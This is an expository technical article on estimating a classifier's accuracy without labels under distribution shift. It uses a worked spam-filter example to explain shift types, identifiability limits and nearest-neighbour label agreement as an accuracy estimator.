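# Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels under distribution shift, and the use of nearest-neighbour agreement

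## The estimation problem and the ways data can shift

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "fraud" or "genuine" for a card payment. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns to the correct class. Developers measure accuracy on examples whose true classes, or labels, they already have, and the measurement holds as long as new inputs resemble those examples. After deployment, the inputs often change. Fraudsters change tactics or a hospital buys a new scanner, and the old measurement no longer describes how well the classifier works. This kind of difference between the data used to measure accuracy and the data the classifier receives in use is called a distribution shift.

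Measuring a classifier's accuracy on new data requires labels, which may arrive months later or never. Without them, accuracy must be estimated from the unlabelled inputs, the classifier's outputs on them and older labelled data. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, named this problem automatic model evaluation; others call it unsupervised accuracy estimation or out-of-distribution performance prediction. One approach finds each input's nearest neighbours, the labelled examples most similar to it, and counts how often the classifier's prediction agrees with their labels. Other approaches reweight the old labelled data, use the classifier's output probabilities, or compare several classifiers with one another.

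### The set-up and a small example

Let f be a fixed, trained classifier that predicts f(x) for an input x with true label y. The reference data are labelled pairs (x, y) from before or outside deployment that were not used to train f, so f's accuracy on them is a fair measurement. The deployment data are a batch of unlabelled inputs. The goal is to estimate the probability that f(x) = y for an input from the deployment distribution. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use the same setup in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, with the terms "source" and "target" for reference and deployment, and stress that the aim is to evaluate f, not to improve it.

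The running example is a spam filter that receives two kinds of message, A and B. It labels every A message "legitimate" and every B message "spam". On the reference data, it is right on 95% of A messages and 70% of B messages. The deployment data come in two versions, both with far more B messages than the reference data.

| Data | Share of A | Share of B | Right on A | Right on B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
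| Reference | 80% | 20% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Deployment, first version | 50% | 50% | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Deployment, second version | 50% | 50% | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |

Each accuracy is a weighted average, for instance 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825. The accuracy measured on a real batch varies around this average. With 1,000 messages and a true rate of 82.5%, the standard deviation is about 1.2 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two batches could easily be due to chance.

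### Why labels come late or never

*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) sorts label delays into zero, positive and infinite. Card fraud has both positive and infinite delays. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at the payment network Mastercard write that confirmation of a fraud often arrives one to six months after the payment, because investigations, customer disputes and chargebacks take that long. They call this interval a "blind period".

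Other fraud labels never arrive. Dhama (2026), in *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, also from Mastercard, explains that a bank must authorise the payment, someone must report it as fraud, and the case must mature before a label arrives. Even then, the label may be wrong. In one dataset that Sethi and colleagues used, with over three million transactions a month, the issuing bank declined about half of them. Nobody finds out whether a declined payment would have been fraud. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe the same gap in lending, where only accepted applicants reveal whether they repay. The model's own decisions then determine which labels arrive, and accuracy on those cases can mislead even when there are many of them.

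In medicine, labels are delayed because disease takes time to show. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI support for reading mammograms on 106,000 women. To learn which cancers the screening had missed, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screen and before the next round. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, all participants had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, and only then could the team compare the 82 interval cancers in the group screened with AI support with the 93 in the group screened without it. The share of cancers that radiologists appear to have caught also depends on the length of follow-up. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, radiologists had caught 93% of the cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the examination, 73% of those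 diagnosed within 24 months, and 33% of those diagnosed within 48.

People can sometimes be paid to label data on request, but Garg and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive and slow, especially when the distribution keeps shifting and each new set of labels becomes outdated.

### What one can compute without labels

Most modern classifiers output a probability for every class and predict the class with the highest probability, which is called the confidence of the prediction. A classifier is calibrated if its accuracy equals its confidence at every confidence value. For example, 70% of its predictions with confidence 0.7 are correct.

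Whether a classifier is calibrated depends on the data. Suppose the spam filter has confidence 0.95 in its predictions on A and 0.70 in its predictions on B. It is then calibrated on both the reference data and the first version of the deployment data. In the second version, its confidence on B is still 0.70 but only 40% of those predictions are right, so it is not calibrated there.

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent an input. In a neural network, it usually consists of the values in a late layer; Deng and Zheng used the second-to-last. Each input becomes a point in a space of perhaps several hundred dimensions, and training tends to place inputs of the same class near one another.

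The k nearest neighbours of a new input are the k stored examples (say, ten) whose embeddings are closest to its own. If the embedding separates A and B well, the neighbours of a new B message are other B messages. About 70% of the B messages in the reference data are spam, which is some evidence about whether the new one is spam. Distance depends on the model that produces the embedding, and two messages that look alike to a reader may be far apart.

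### Estimating a value and ranking models

Papers in this field pursue two aims that are easy to confuse. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls them dataset-centric and model-centric evaluation. The first estimates one classifier's accuracy on a series of datasets, such as monthly batches, and the second predicts which of many candidate classifiers will do best on a single dataset.

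For the team with one classifier the natural measure is the estimation error: the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. An estimate of 80% for the first version of the spam filter's deployment data is off by 2.5 points. When the task is to choose among models, only their order matters, and the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the n models by score and again by true accuracy, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and computes

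ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A ρ of 1 means the score ranks the models in the same order as their true accuracy, and −1 means the reverse order. Some papers instead use Kendall's correlation, which counts the pairs of models in the right order. A score exactly ten points below every model's true accuracy has a ρ of 1, but it is useless for checking whether accuracy has fallen below 80%.

Only a few earlier methods estimate accuracy directly, according to Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), whose *ODP-Bench* compared ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. The rest produce a surrogate score that should rise and fall with accuracy. Converting this score into an accuracy estimate requires fitting a line to batches whose accuracy is known.

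Deng and Zheng tried this in 2020 with artificially altered images. They measured the distance between the training data and each altered test set, and found that it had a rank correlation of about −0.91 with accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Although the distance ordered the test sets well, the fitted line made a large error for a classifier of handwritten digits. It predicted an accuracy of 50.14% on USPS, a separate collection of digits, where the true accuracy was 64.08%. On photographs of house numbers, the same method was off by less than a point.

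Success at one task carries over poorly to the other. Deng and colleagues judge the one-classifier task by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the scores explains. One of their scores, which measures how evenly a classifier's predictions are spread over the classes, had a mean R² of 0.914 for fixed classifiers across many test sets. For ranking different classifiers on a single test set, its mean ρ was 0.529, and ρ was negative on two of the test sets. R² and ρ are on different scales, so the gap between them is not a precise measure of the loss, but a negative ρ means the score tended to rank more accurate classifiers lower. R² can also mislead, because it ignores the direction of the line and a few outliers can inflate it. Yu and colleagues show one case where R² is 0.881 but ρ is −0.911, meaning the ranking is almost reversed.

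Rank correlation depends on how far apart the true accuracies are. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) ranked 15 text domains by a classifier's estimated accuracy on each. When they widened the gap between the best and worst domains by introducing errors, the rank correlations rose. A monitor whose estimates are never off by more than one point can therefore still show a low rank correlation over a year in which accuracy hardly changed.

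### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Any shift is a change in the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x together with label y. One can factorise it in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y).

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), equals p(x) p(y | x), the mix of inputs times the probability of each label given the input. It also equals p(y) p(x | y), the class frequencies times the distribution of inputs within each class.

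Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The first version of the spam example is covariate shift, because the share of B messages grows but a B message is as likely to be spam as before. Spam also rises from 18% to 37.5% of messages, so a change in class frequencies does not prove label shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes this "mixed" covariate shift from the "pure" kind, which leaves p(y) unchanged. Garg and colleagues also require deployment inputs to lie within the range of the reference inputs, because the reference data would hold no evidence about, for example, a third kind of message.

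Label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, is a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. This assumption suits problems in which the label causes the input. In the example from *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023), diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic can increase the number of patients without changing the symptoms of the disease.

In the spam filter example, 82 of 100 reference messages are legitimate, 76 of them of kind A, and 18 are spam, 14 of them of kind B. If spam doubles to 36% of messages and the mix of kinds within each class stays the same, the filter is still right on 76/82 of legitimate messages (93%) and 14/18 of spam (78%), but its overall accuracy falls from 90% to about 87%. Prati and de Faria monitor these per-class rates because they stay constant under label shift while accuracy changes.

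From here on, concept drift means a change in p(y | x). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a new tax law that changes whether a taxpayer with the same attributes counts as compliant. In the second version of the spam example, the share of spam within B falls from 70% to 40%. The inputs don't reveal this change, since they are half A and half B in both versions, yet the accuracies differ by 15 points. Every estimate without labels therefore has to assume something about the shift.

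Strictly, the definition also covers label shift, because label shift also changes p(y | x). When spam doubled, the probability that a B message is spam rose from 70% to about 86%. But under label shift, Bayes' rule determines the new p(y | x) from the new class frequencies, whereas without such a constraint p(y | x) can change in any way.

Detecting a shift is therefore a different task from estimating its effect on accuracy. For example, increasing the share of kind A from 80% to 95% clearly changes p(x), but it would raise the filter's accuracy to almost 94%. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) criticise drift detection for this reason, as a poor proxy for the effect on performance. Sethi and colleagues found that the usual statistical tests tend to raise false alarms over harmless covariate shift and to miss real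 degradation.

### Two meanings of "concept drift", and its tempo

Much of the literature uses "concept drift" more broadly. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines it as any change in p(x, y) over time, whether from p(x), p(y | x) or both. Webb and colleagues define it the same way and complain that the field applies its terms inconsistently. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a drift-detection library, reserves the term for changes in p(y | x), as do Prati and de Faria. Both versions of the spam example are concept drift under the broad definition, but only the second is under the narrow one.

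Authors who prefer the broad sense often call a change in p(y | x) "real" drift and a change in p(x) alone "virtual" drift. The word "virtual" is misleading, because the filter loses 7.5 points in the first version with no change in what counts as spam. Komorniczak (2026), however, in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, describes virtual drift as not yet tied to a loss of performance.

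Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. Abrupt drift happens in a single step, for example when a sensor fails or an engineer replaces one. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a time, and a batch contains cases from both. *CaDrift* (2026) lists incremental drift separately, as a slight change at every step. In recurring drift, an old distribution comes back, as seasonal shopping habits do.

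The timing of a shift affects what a batch estimate refers to. If the share of B rises from 20% to 50% in equal monthly steps over three months, the filter's accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%, 85% and then 82.5%, and each monthly drop is only about twice the sampling noise of a batch of 1,000. If instead the rule for B changes overnight in the middle of a half-and-half batch, the accuracy over that batch is 75%, which was not the accuracy on any single day. When drift recurs, old reference data is worth keeping, because last December's labelled messages may resemble this December's more closely than November's do.

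## Why every label-free estimate needs an assumption about the shift

The two versions of the spam filter's deployment data have the same mix of messages and the same predictions, confidences and embeddings, so they look identical without labels. But 70% of B messages are spam in the first version and only 40% in the second, which lowers the filter's accuracy from 82.5% to 67.5%.

Any method that works without new labels computes its estimate from the reference data, the deployment inputs and the models' outputs. These are the same in both versions, so the estimate is too. A method that returns 82.5% is correct in the first version and 15 points too high in the second. Returning 75% would limit the error to 7.5 points in either version, and no label-free method can guarantee a smaller error.

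These are only two of many possibilities. If the share of spam among B messages could be anything, the filter's accuracy could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%. If the share among A messages could also be anything, the range would be 0% to 100%. If we assume that the spam share of B has moved by at most 10 points from 70% and that A is unchanged, the range narrows to between 77.5% and 87.5%.

### Identifiability

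A quantity is identifiable if knowing everything observable exactly would leave only one possible value for it. Here, the observable distributions are the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the reference data and the distribution of inputs in deployment. Garg and colleagues proved that an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy is identifiable if and only if these two distributions, together with the assumptions about the shift, leave only one possible p(y | x) in deployment.

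One direction of the proof is immediate, because p(x) and p(y | x) together determine every classifier's accuracy. For the other direction, suppose there are two classes and two different rules, P and P′, both fit the observations. Wherever the rules differ, let a classifier predict the class that is less likely under P than under P′. Its error is then strictly higher under P, so its accuracy has at least two possible values. In the spam example, suppose 70% of B messages are spam under P and 40% under P′. A classifier that calls every B message legitimate has these same error rates on B.

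Anyone who knew p(y | x) could also pick the most likely class for every input. Garg and colleagues therefore conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is, in general, as hard as identifying the best possible classifier.

The proposition concerns methods that must work for any classifier. For one fixed classifier, changes in p(y | x) can cancel out. If the spam filter's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% on A messages and rose from 70% to 80% on B messages, its accuracy on a half-and-half batch would still be 82.5%. It would then be enough to make the weaker assumption that gains and losses balance, but we would need a reason to believe it.

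Upper bounds on the error have the same problem. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) restates a standard bound that adds three terms: the error on the labelled data, a discrepancy between the two input distributions, and a joint error λ. The joint error is the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions that any one candidate classifier achieves. For the spam filter, let the candidates be the four classifiers that assign one class to each kind of message. The error on the reference data is 10% and the discrepancy is 30 points in both versions, but λ is 27.5% in the first and 40.5% in the second. Only λ differs between the versions, and computing it requires deployment labels. The bound is also very loose, at 67.5% and 80.5% for true errors of 17.5% and 32.5%.

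### The same data under covariate shift and label shift

Suppose someone knows that the shift is either pure covariate shift or pure label shift, but not which. The table shows 10,000 messages from the reference data and two possible deployment batches. Both batches are half A and half B.

| Messages | Reference | Deployment under covariate shift | Deployment under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
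| A, legitimate | 7,600 | 4,750 | 3,654 |
| A, spam | 400 | 250 | 1,346 |
| B, legitimate | 600 | 1,500 | 288 |
| B, spam | 1,400 | 3,500 | 4,712 |
| Accuracy of the spam filter | 90% | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Accuracy of a filter that calls everything legitimate | 82% | 62.5% | 39.4% |

Under covariate shift, 95% of A messages are still legitimate and 70% of B messages are still spam. Under label shift, the proportions of A and B within each class stay fixed instead, so 92.7% of legitimate messages and 22.2% of spam messages are still A. If half of all messages are A, then about 60.6% of all messages must be spam.

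The choice of assumption matters little for the original filter, because its accuracy falls on A and rises on B by similar amounts. The choice makes a difference of 23 points for the filter that marks every message as legitimate. An estimator that is correct under one assumption is wrong under the other, and we can't tell from the unlabelled messages which assumption applies.

Garg and colleagues make this argument with an example in which the input is a single number. Each class follows its own bell curve, and only the proportions in which the two curves are mixed change in deployment. They conclude that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. If the classes are equally common in the reference data and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the curves, both assumptions give the same error. This exception doesn't affect their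 broader conclusion that no single method can be right under every kind of shift.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under pure label shift, the share of A in the spam example must be between 22.2%, its share among spam, and 92.7%, its share among legitimate messages, so a batch with 95% A messages would rule out pure label shift. Covariate shift is compatible with any mix of A and B. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes types of shift as generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data.

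### More data and stronger models

The standard deviation of the measured share of B is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 unlabelled messages and 0.05 with a million. The 15-point gap between the two versions stays the same, because it does not come from sampling noise. More unlabelled inputs make our estimate of the input distribution more precise, but we cannot use them to tell which of the compatible labelling rules produced the data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same reasoning to prediction sets, which are lists of candidate labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability.

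A stronger model trained only on the old labels has the same limitation. It may predict B's 70% spam share perfectly and still be wrong once the share is 40%. A language model that knows about recent spam campaigns might do better, but that knowledge comes from outside the data, and using it for the estimate means assuming it is correct.

A stronger model does help when the inputs have changed in a way the old embedding doesn't capture. Suppose the filter's embedding doesn't separate two subkinds of B, B1 with 85% spam and B2 with 10%. If B1 makes up 80% of B in the reference data and 40% in deployment, the spam share of B falls from 70% to 40%. This is concept drift within B as a whole, but it is covariate shift for a model that separates B1 from B2, and the correct accuracy estimate of 67.5% can then be computed from the old labels.

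### What each family of estimators assumes

| Family | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | A deployment input has the same label probabilities as the labelled examples closest to it in the embedding. |
| Reweighting by input | The probability of each label given the input is unchanged, and the reference data cover all deployment inputs. |
| Reweighting by class | The distribution of inputs within each class is unchanged. |
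| Confidence | The classifier is calibrated on the deployment data, or a confidence threshold fitted on the reference data still gives the right error rate. |
| Agreement between models | On the deployment data, models disagree with one another about as often as each of them is wrong. |

In both versions of the spam example, nearest-neighbour agreement with the old labels, reweighting by input, and average confidence all give an estimated accuracy of 82.5%. Matching estimates are therefore weak evidence of the classifier's true accuracy when they share an assumption.

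The condition that the reference data cover all deployment inputs is easy to overlook. If a tenth of deployment messages were of a new kind C, the filter's accuracy could lie anywhere in a range of 10 percentage points, even if nothing had changed for A and B. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept drift also has no definite value in this case, because the reference distribution does not determine p(y | x) for inputs that never occur in it. They instead pair deployment inputs with nearby reference inputs and compare the label distributions of each pair. This requires labels for both the reference and deployment data, so it can help explain a drop in accuracy afterwards but cannot estimate accuracy when deployment labels are missing.

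A simulation with customer data shows how much the choice of assumption can matter. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel, and lowered recorded user activity in two ways. In one, less active users became more common. In the other, a database fault set the recorded activity of a random half of the users to zero, although their behaviour hadn't changed. The fault changes p(y | x) for the recorded inputs, because the users with zero recorded activity now include many who are active and unlikely to cancel.

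The team compared two estimators with the guess that performance had not changed. Reweighting gives more weight to reference users who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport pairs current records with reference records and transfers the reference labels, assuming that only the recorded values have changed. The table gives the mean absolute error in the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted cancellations that are real with the share of real cancellations that the classifier finds.

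| Cause of the drop in activity | No change assumed | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well only when its own assumption held. When both causes were present, each did worse than guessing that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose monitoring the data pipeline, for example by logging failed joins between tables, which adds information that the inputs alone don't contain.

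### How often real shifts change p(y | x)

The impossibility results allow any shift, including ones chosen to defeat the estimator. Most real shifts are not chosen that way, so an assumption such as covariate shift might hold often enough to be useful. Researchers can check this on old datasets that have labels from both the source and target distributions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied tabular data (records with fixed columns such as age and occupation). Using US census and traffic data, they trained classifiers on one place or period and tested them on another. They split the loss of accuracy into two parts by comparing performance on inputs that are common in both datasets. A difference there comes from a change in p(y | x), and they attributed the rest of the loss to the change in inputs.

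They examined 169 pairs of datasets in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Concept drift accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of these pairs, and for over 60% in 70.2%. The last column below multiplies the loss by the share due to concept drift. This roughly indicates the error of an estimate that handles the change in inputs perfectly but misses the change in p(y &#124; x).

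| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to concept drift | Loss missed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 9.2 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 6.8 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 16.1 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 10.2 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 13.0 |
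| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.8 |

The 169 pairs all had large losses, so the percentages don't describe shifts in general. Most of the pairs also compare places, while a team that monitors one classifier usually compares periods. The table's only shift over time is mostly a change in inputs, which is encouraging but is just one case. Liu and colleagues also examined several older benchmarks that compare demographic groups. They found that a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained for that group, which suggests that p(y | x) differed little.

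*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 7,650 pairs of US states across three census tasks. It too found that concept drift was the main component of the shifts.

The probable cause is missing columns. When Liu and colleagues added a census variable on the ability to speak English to the income data, the loss between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. As with the subkinds B1 and B2, the apparent change in p(y | x) was largely a change in an input the classifier had not received.

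Liu and colleagues expect concept drift to be rarer in images and text, because the picture or passage usually contains what a person needs to label it. They argue for this rather than measuring it. If they are right, estimators that do well on images may still fail on records such as payments or loan applications.

Even where p(y | x) changes, the size of the change may be predictable. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which research groups at 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments, covering 25 hypotheses. The paper used data from one site to predict the result at another. When it adjusted only for differences in age, education and other recorded traits, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 95% of the results. But the change in outcomes given the traits was usually smaller than the change in the traits themselves,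 with both measured in standard deviations. Intervals that used this relation reached the intended coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

Their explanation is that many small, independent disturbances affect recorded and unrecorded traits alike, so the size of the visible change indicates the likely size of the hidden one. By this reasoning, if a batch's inputs have hardly changed, its p(y | x) probably hasn't changed much either.

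Jin and colleagues studied experimental effects, not classifier accuracy. They limit the claim to settings like theirs, where every site tried to follow the same protocol, and exclude cases such as a switch from recruiting students to middle-aged people. The explanation fits spam and fraud poorly, because spammers and fraudsters change their behaviour deliberately and benefit when the inputs look the same as before.

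## How nearest-neighbour agreement is computed and what it measures

Nearest-neighbour agreement uses the labels of similar reference examples in place of the missing ones. It has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of every reference example and every deployment input with the same model.
2. For each deployment input, find the k reference examples with the closest embeddings.
3. Calculate the share of those k examples whose recorded label matches the classifier's prediction for the deployment input.
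4. Average these shares over the whole batch.

If the spam filter labels a new B message "spam" and 7 of its 10 nearest reference messages are spam, that message contributes 0.7 to the average. The calculation doesn't use the filter's predictions for the reference messages.

### Four scores that are easy to confuse

Other scores also compare an input with its neighbours but measure different things. In the table, u is a deployment input, f(u) is the prediction for it, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The score for a batch is the average over its inputs.

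| Score | Value for one deployment input u | What u is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | (1/k) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = f(u)] | The recorded labels yᵢ of the k nearest reference examples |
| Vote agreement | 1[most common yᵢ = f(u)] | The majority vote of the same k labels |
| Neighbour consistency | (1/k) Σⱼ 1[f(uⱼ) = f(u)] | The predictions for the k nearest other deployment inputs uⱼ |
| Perturbation consistency | (1/r) Σₛ 1[f(uₛ) = f(u)] | The predictions for r slightly altered copies uₛ of u |

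The four steps above produce label agreement. Neighbour consistency and perturbation consistency use no labels at all.

The next table gives the scores on the first version of the spam filter's deployment data, where half the messages are of kind B and 70% of those are spam. The calculation assumes that A messages have only A neighbours and B messages only B neighbours, that a slight alteration doesn't change a message's kind, and that k is about 100. The two extra filters are the original with its outputs swapped and one that labels every message legitimate.

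| Filter | True accuracy | Label agreement | Vote agreement | Neighbour consistency | Perturbation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5% | 82.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outputs swapped | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Everything legitimate | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Label agreement equals accuracy for each of the three filters. Both consistency scores are 100% for every filter, because each filter gives all messages of one kind the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Vote agreement compares a filter with a second classifier, the majority vote, which labels A messages legitimate and B messages spam. The original filter does the same, so the two agree on every message, including the 17.5% that both get wrong.

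None of these scores changes in the second version of the deployment data, which looks the same without labels.

### Why label agreement approaches accuracy

Suppose the classifier predicts class c for a deployment input u, and the nearest reference example is x. The recorded label of x is c with probability p(c | x). If x is close to u, and label probabilities change gradually across the embedding, then p(c | x) is close to p(c | u). If p(y | x) is also the same in the reference and deployment data, p(c | u) is the probability that the unseen label of u is c, which is the probability that the prediction is right. Averaging over the deployment inputs gives

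expected label agreement → average of P(y = f(u) | u) over deployment = accuracy.

The same argument holds for the second nearest example and the third, so the limit is the same for any fixed k.

Unlabelled data are enough to measure how close the neighbours are, but not to confirm the assumption about p(y | x). As the reference set grows, the distance from u to its nearest reference example shrinks towards zero, provided the reference distribution can produce inputs arbitrarily close to u. It can't produce inputs close to a new kind of message C, so the nearest reference examples stay far away however many there are.

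The more gradually class probabilities change, the less the distance between neighbours can affect their label agreement. *Maximum Margin Multiclass Nearest Neighbors* (2014) assumes that no class probability changes by more than L per unit of distance, and uses this to bound the effect of distance on the chance that two neighbours' labels differ. The same step works for label agreement, whose expected value is off by at most L times the average distance to the neighbours. If the probability of spam changes by at most 5 percentage points per unit and the neighbours are 0.4 units away on average, the error from distance is at most 2 points. In practice L is unknown. In *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, Chen and Shah (2018) describe this as a general weakness of nearest-neighbour theory, whose guarantees depend on smoothness constants that are hard to estimate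 for a real dataset.

Label agreement doesn't require the classifier to be smooth. It compares the neighbours' labels with the prediction for u, so it doesn't matter if f switches from "legitimate" to "spam" between u and its neighbour. Measuring how often the classifier was right on the neighbours goes wrong near such a switch, because it evaluates the predictions for the neighbours instead of the one for u.

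### How many neighbours and how many examples

*Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Portier, Truquet and Yamane, 2023) derives how fast an estimate of this kind converges. Its method gives each deployment input the label of one of its k nearest reference examples, picked at random, and treats those labels as real. Label agreement instead averages over all k neighbours, so it has the same expected value with slightly less noise, and the two are identical when k = 1.

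With n reference examples, m deployment inputs and d dimensions, they found an error of the order of

(k/n)^(1/d) + 1/√n + 1/√m.

The first term comes from the distance to the neighbours, the second from randomness in the reference labels, and the third from the random make-up of the deployment batch. Only the first depends on k, and it is smallest at k = 1. This is unusual, because classifying a single input requires many neighbours to average out the randomness in their labels. But an accuracy estimate already averages over the whole batch, so extra neighbours mostly add distance.

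The proof assumes that covariate shift holds, that deployment inputs occur only where reference inputs do, and that the reference data are not too thin anywhere in that region.

The first term grows quickly with the number of dimensions. With 10,000 reference examples and k = 1, it is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.40 in ten and 0.83 in fifty. With a hundred times as many examples, these values fall to 0.001, 0.25 and 0.76. They leave out unknown constants, so they can't be read as errors in percentage points, but they show that more data hardly brings neighbours closer in a high-dimensional space. Embeddings with several hundred dimensions are still usable because the inputs often vary along far fewer directions than the embedding has coordinates, and because the label probabilities in a good embedding are nearly constant over large regions, so even a distant neighbour may have similar label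 probabilities.

In ten dimensions, going from k = 1 to k = 10 raises the first term by only 26%. A larger k also spreads influence more evenly across the reference labels, a small benefit that is absorbed into the formula's constants. With k = 1, some reference examples are by chance the nearest neighbour of five deployment inputs and others of none, so a few labels have a large influence. A k of around ten is therefore reasonable when the tenth neighbour is nearly as close as the first.

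For the spam filter with 1,000 reference and 1,000 deployment messages, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points, even if all reference messages of the same kind have equal influence. Most of that comes from the 200 reference messages of kind B, which represent half of the deployment data. Another 600 labelled B messages would lower the standard deviation to about 1.0 percentage points, while a million deployment messages would leave it almost unchanged.

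### Label agreement as a weighted average

We can add up the same matches by reference example instead of by deployment input. Let Kᵢ be the number of deployment inputs that have reference example i among their k nearest. If the classifier makes the same prediction for example i as for those inputs, then

label agreement = (1/(mk)) Σᵢ Kᵢ · 1[yᵢ = f(xᵢ)].

This is the classifier's accuracy on the reference data, with each example weighted by how often it is the nearest neighbour of a deployment input. Where the predictions differ, the identity needs a correction so that an example counts only for deployment inputs whose prediction matches its label.

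With 1,000 messages in each dataset and k = 1, the 500 deployment messages of kind A have their nearest neighbours among 800 reference messages, so the reference messages of kind A have an average weight of 500/800, or 0.625. The 500 deployment messages of kind B have theirs among 200, for an average weight of 2.5. The weighted accuracy is (800 × 0.625 × 0.95 + 200 × 2.5 × 0.70) / 1,000, or 82.5%.

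The weights 0.625 and 2.5 are also the ratios of the deployment shares to the reference shares, 50/80 and 50/20. This is no accident, as Loog (2021), in *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting*, explains in a paper first presented in 2012. The region of space that is closer to example i than to any other reference example is called its Voronoi cell. Each cell contains roughly 1/n of the reference distribution, so cells are small where reference examples are dense. Multiplying a cell's volume by the density of deployment inputs gives the expected number of deployment inputs in it:

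Kᵢ ≈ (m/n) × (deployment density at xᵢ) / (reference density at xᵢ).

The ratio of densities is the weight that reweighting methods try to estimate by other means. Label agreement obtains it by counting.

Statisticians use a similar method to study medical treatments and social programmes. To estimate what would have happened to treated people without the treatment, they match each one with the k most similar untreated people and average those people's outcomes. Portier and colleagues point out that this gives each untreated person the same kind of weight, Kᵢ/k. They also cite a 2023 result by Lin and colleagues that these weights converge to the true density ratio only if k grows with the data. With a fixed k, each weight stays noisy, but the average over all examples can still converge to the right value.

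Loog also tried adding one to every count, so that no reference example has a weight of zero. Loog used the weights to train classifiers, and the extra count usually helped on 14 small datasets. In one case it cut a classifier's average error from 42.0% to 13.6%. Adding one is a poor idea for estimating accuracy, because it pulls the weights back towards the old mix of inputs. In the spam example, the weights become 1.625 and 3.5, and the estimate rises from 82.5% to 86.25%, halfway back to the reference accuracy of 90%.

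### Choosing the embedding and the distance

Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of embedding or distance can make nearest-neighbour prediction impossible, and the same is true of label agreement. An embedding can contain too little information or too much.

An embedding contains too little information if it merges inputs with different label probabilities, as in the earlier example of the subkinds B1 and B2. The classifier under evaluation may have discarded the distinction between such inputs, which is a reason to consider an embedding from a different, more general model.

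The most extreme choice of embedding is the classifier's output probabilities alone. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses them for a related score because examples of the same class lie closest together in that space. For label agreement, this choice requires that inputs with the same outputs have the same label probabilities before and after the shift, which is a stronger assumption than an unchanged p(y | x). The result is much like looking up how often the classifier was right on the reference data at each level of confidence.

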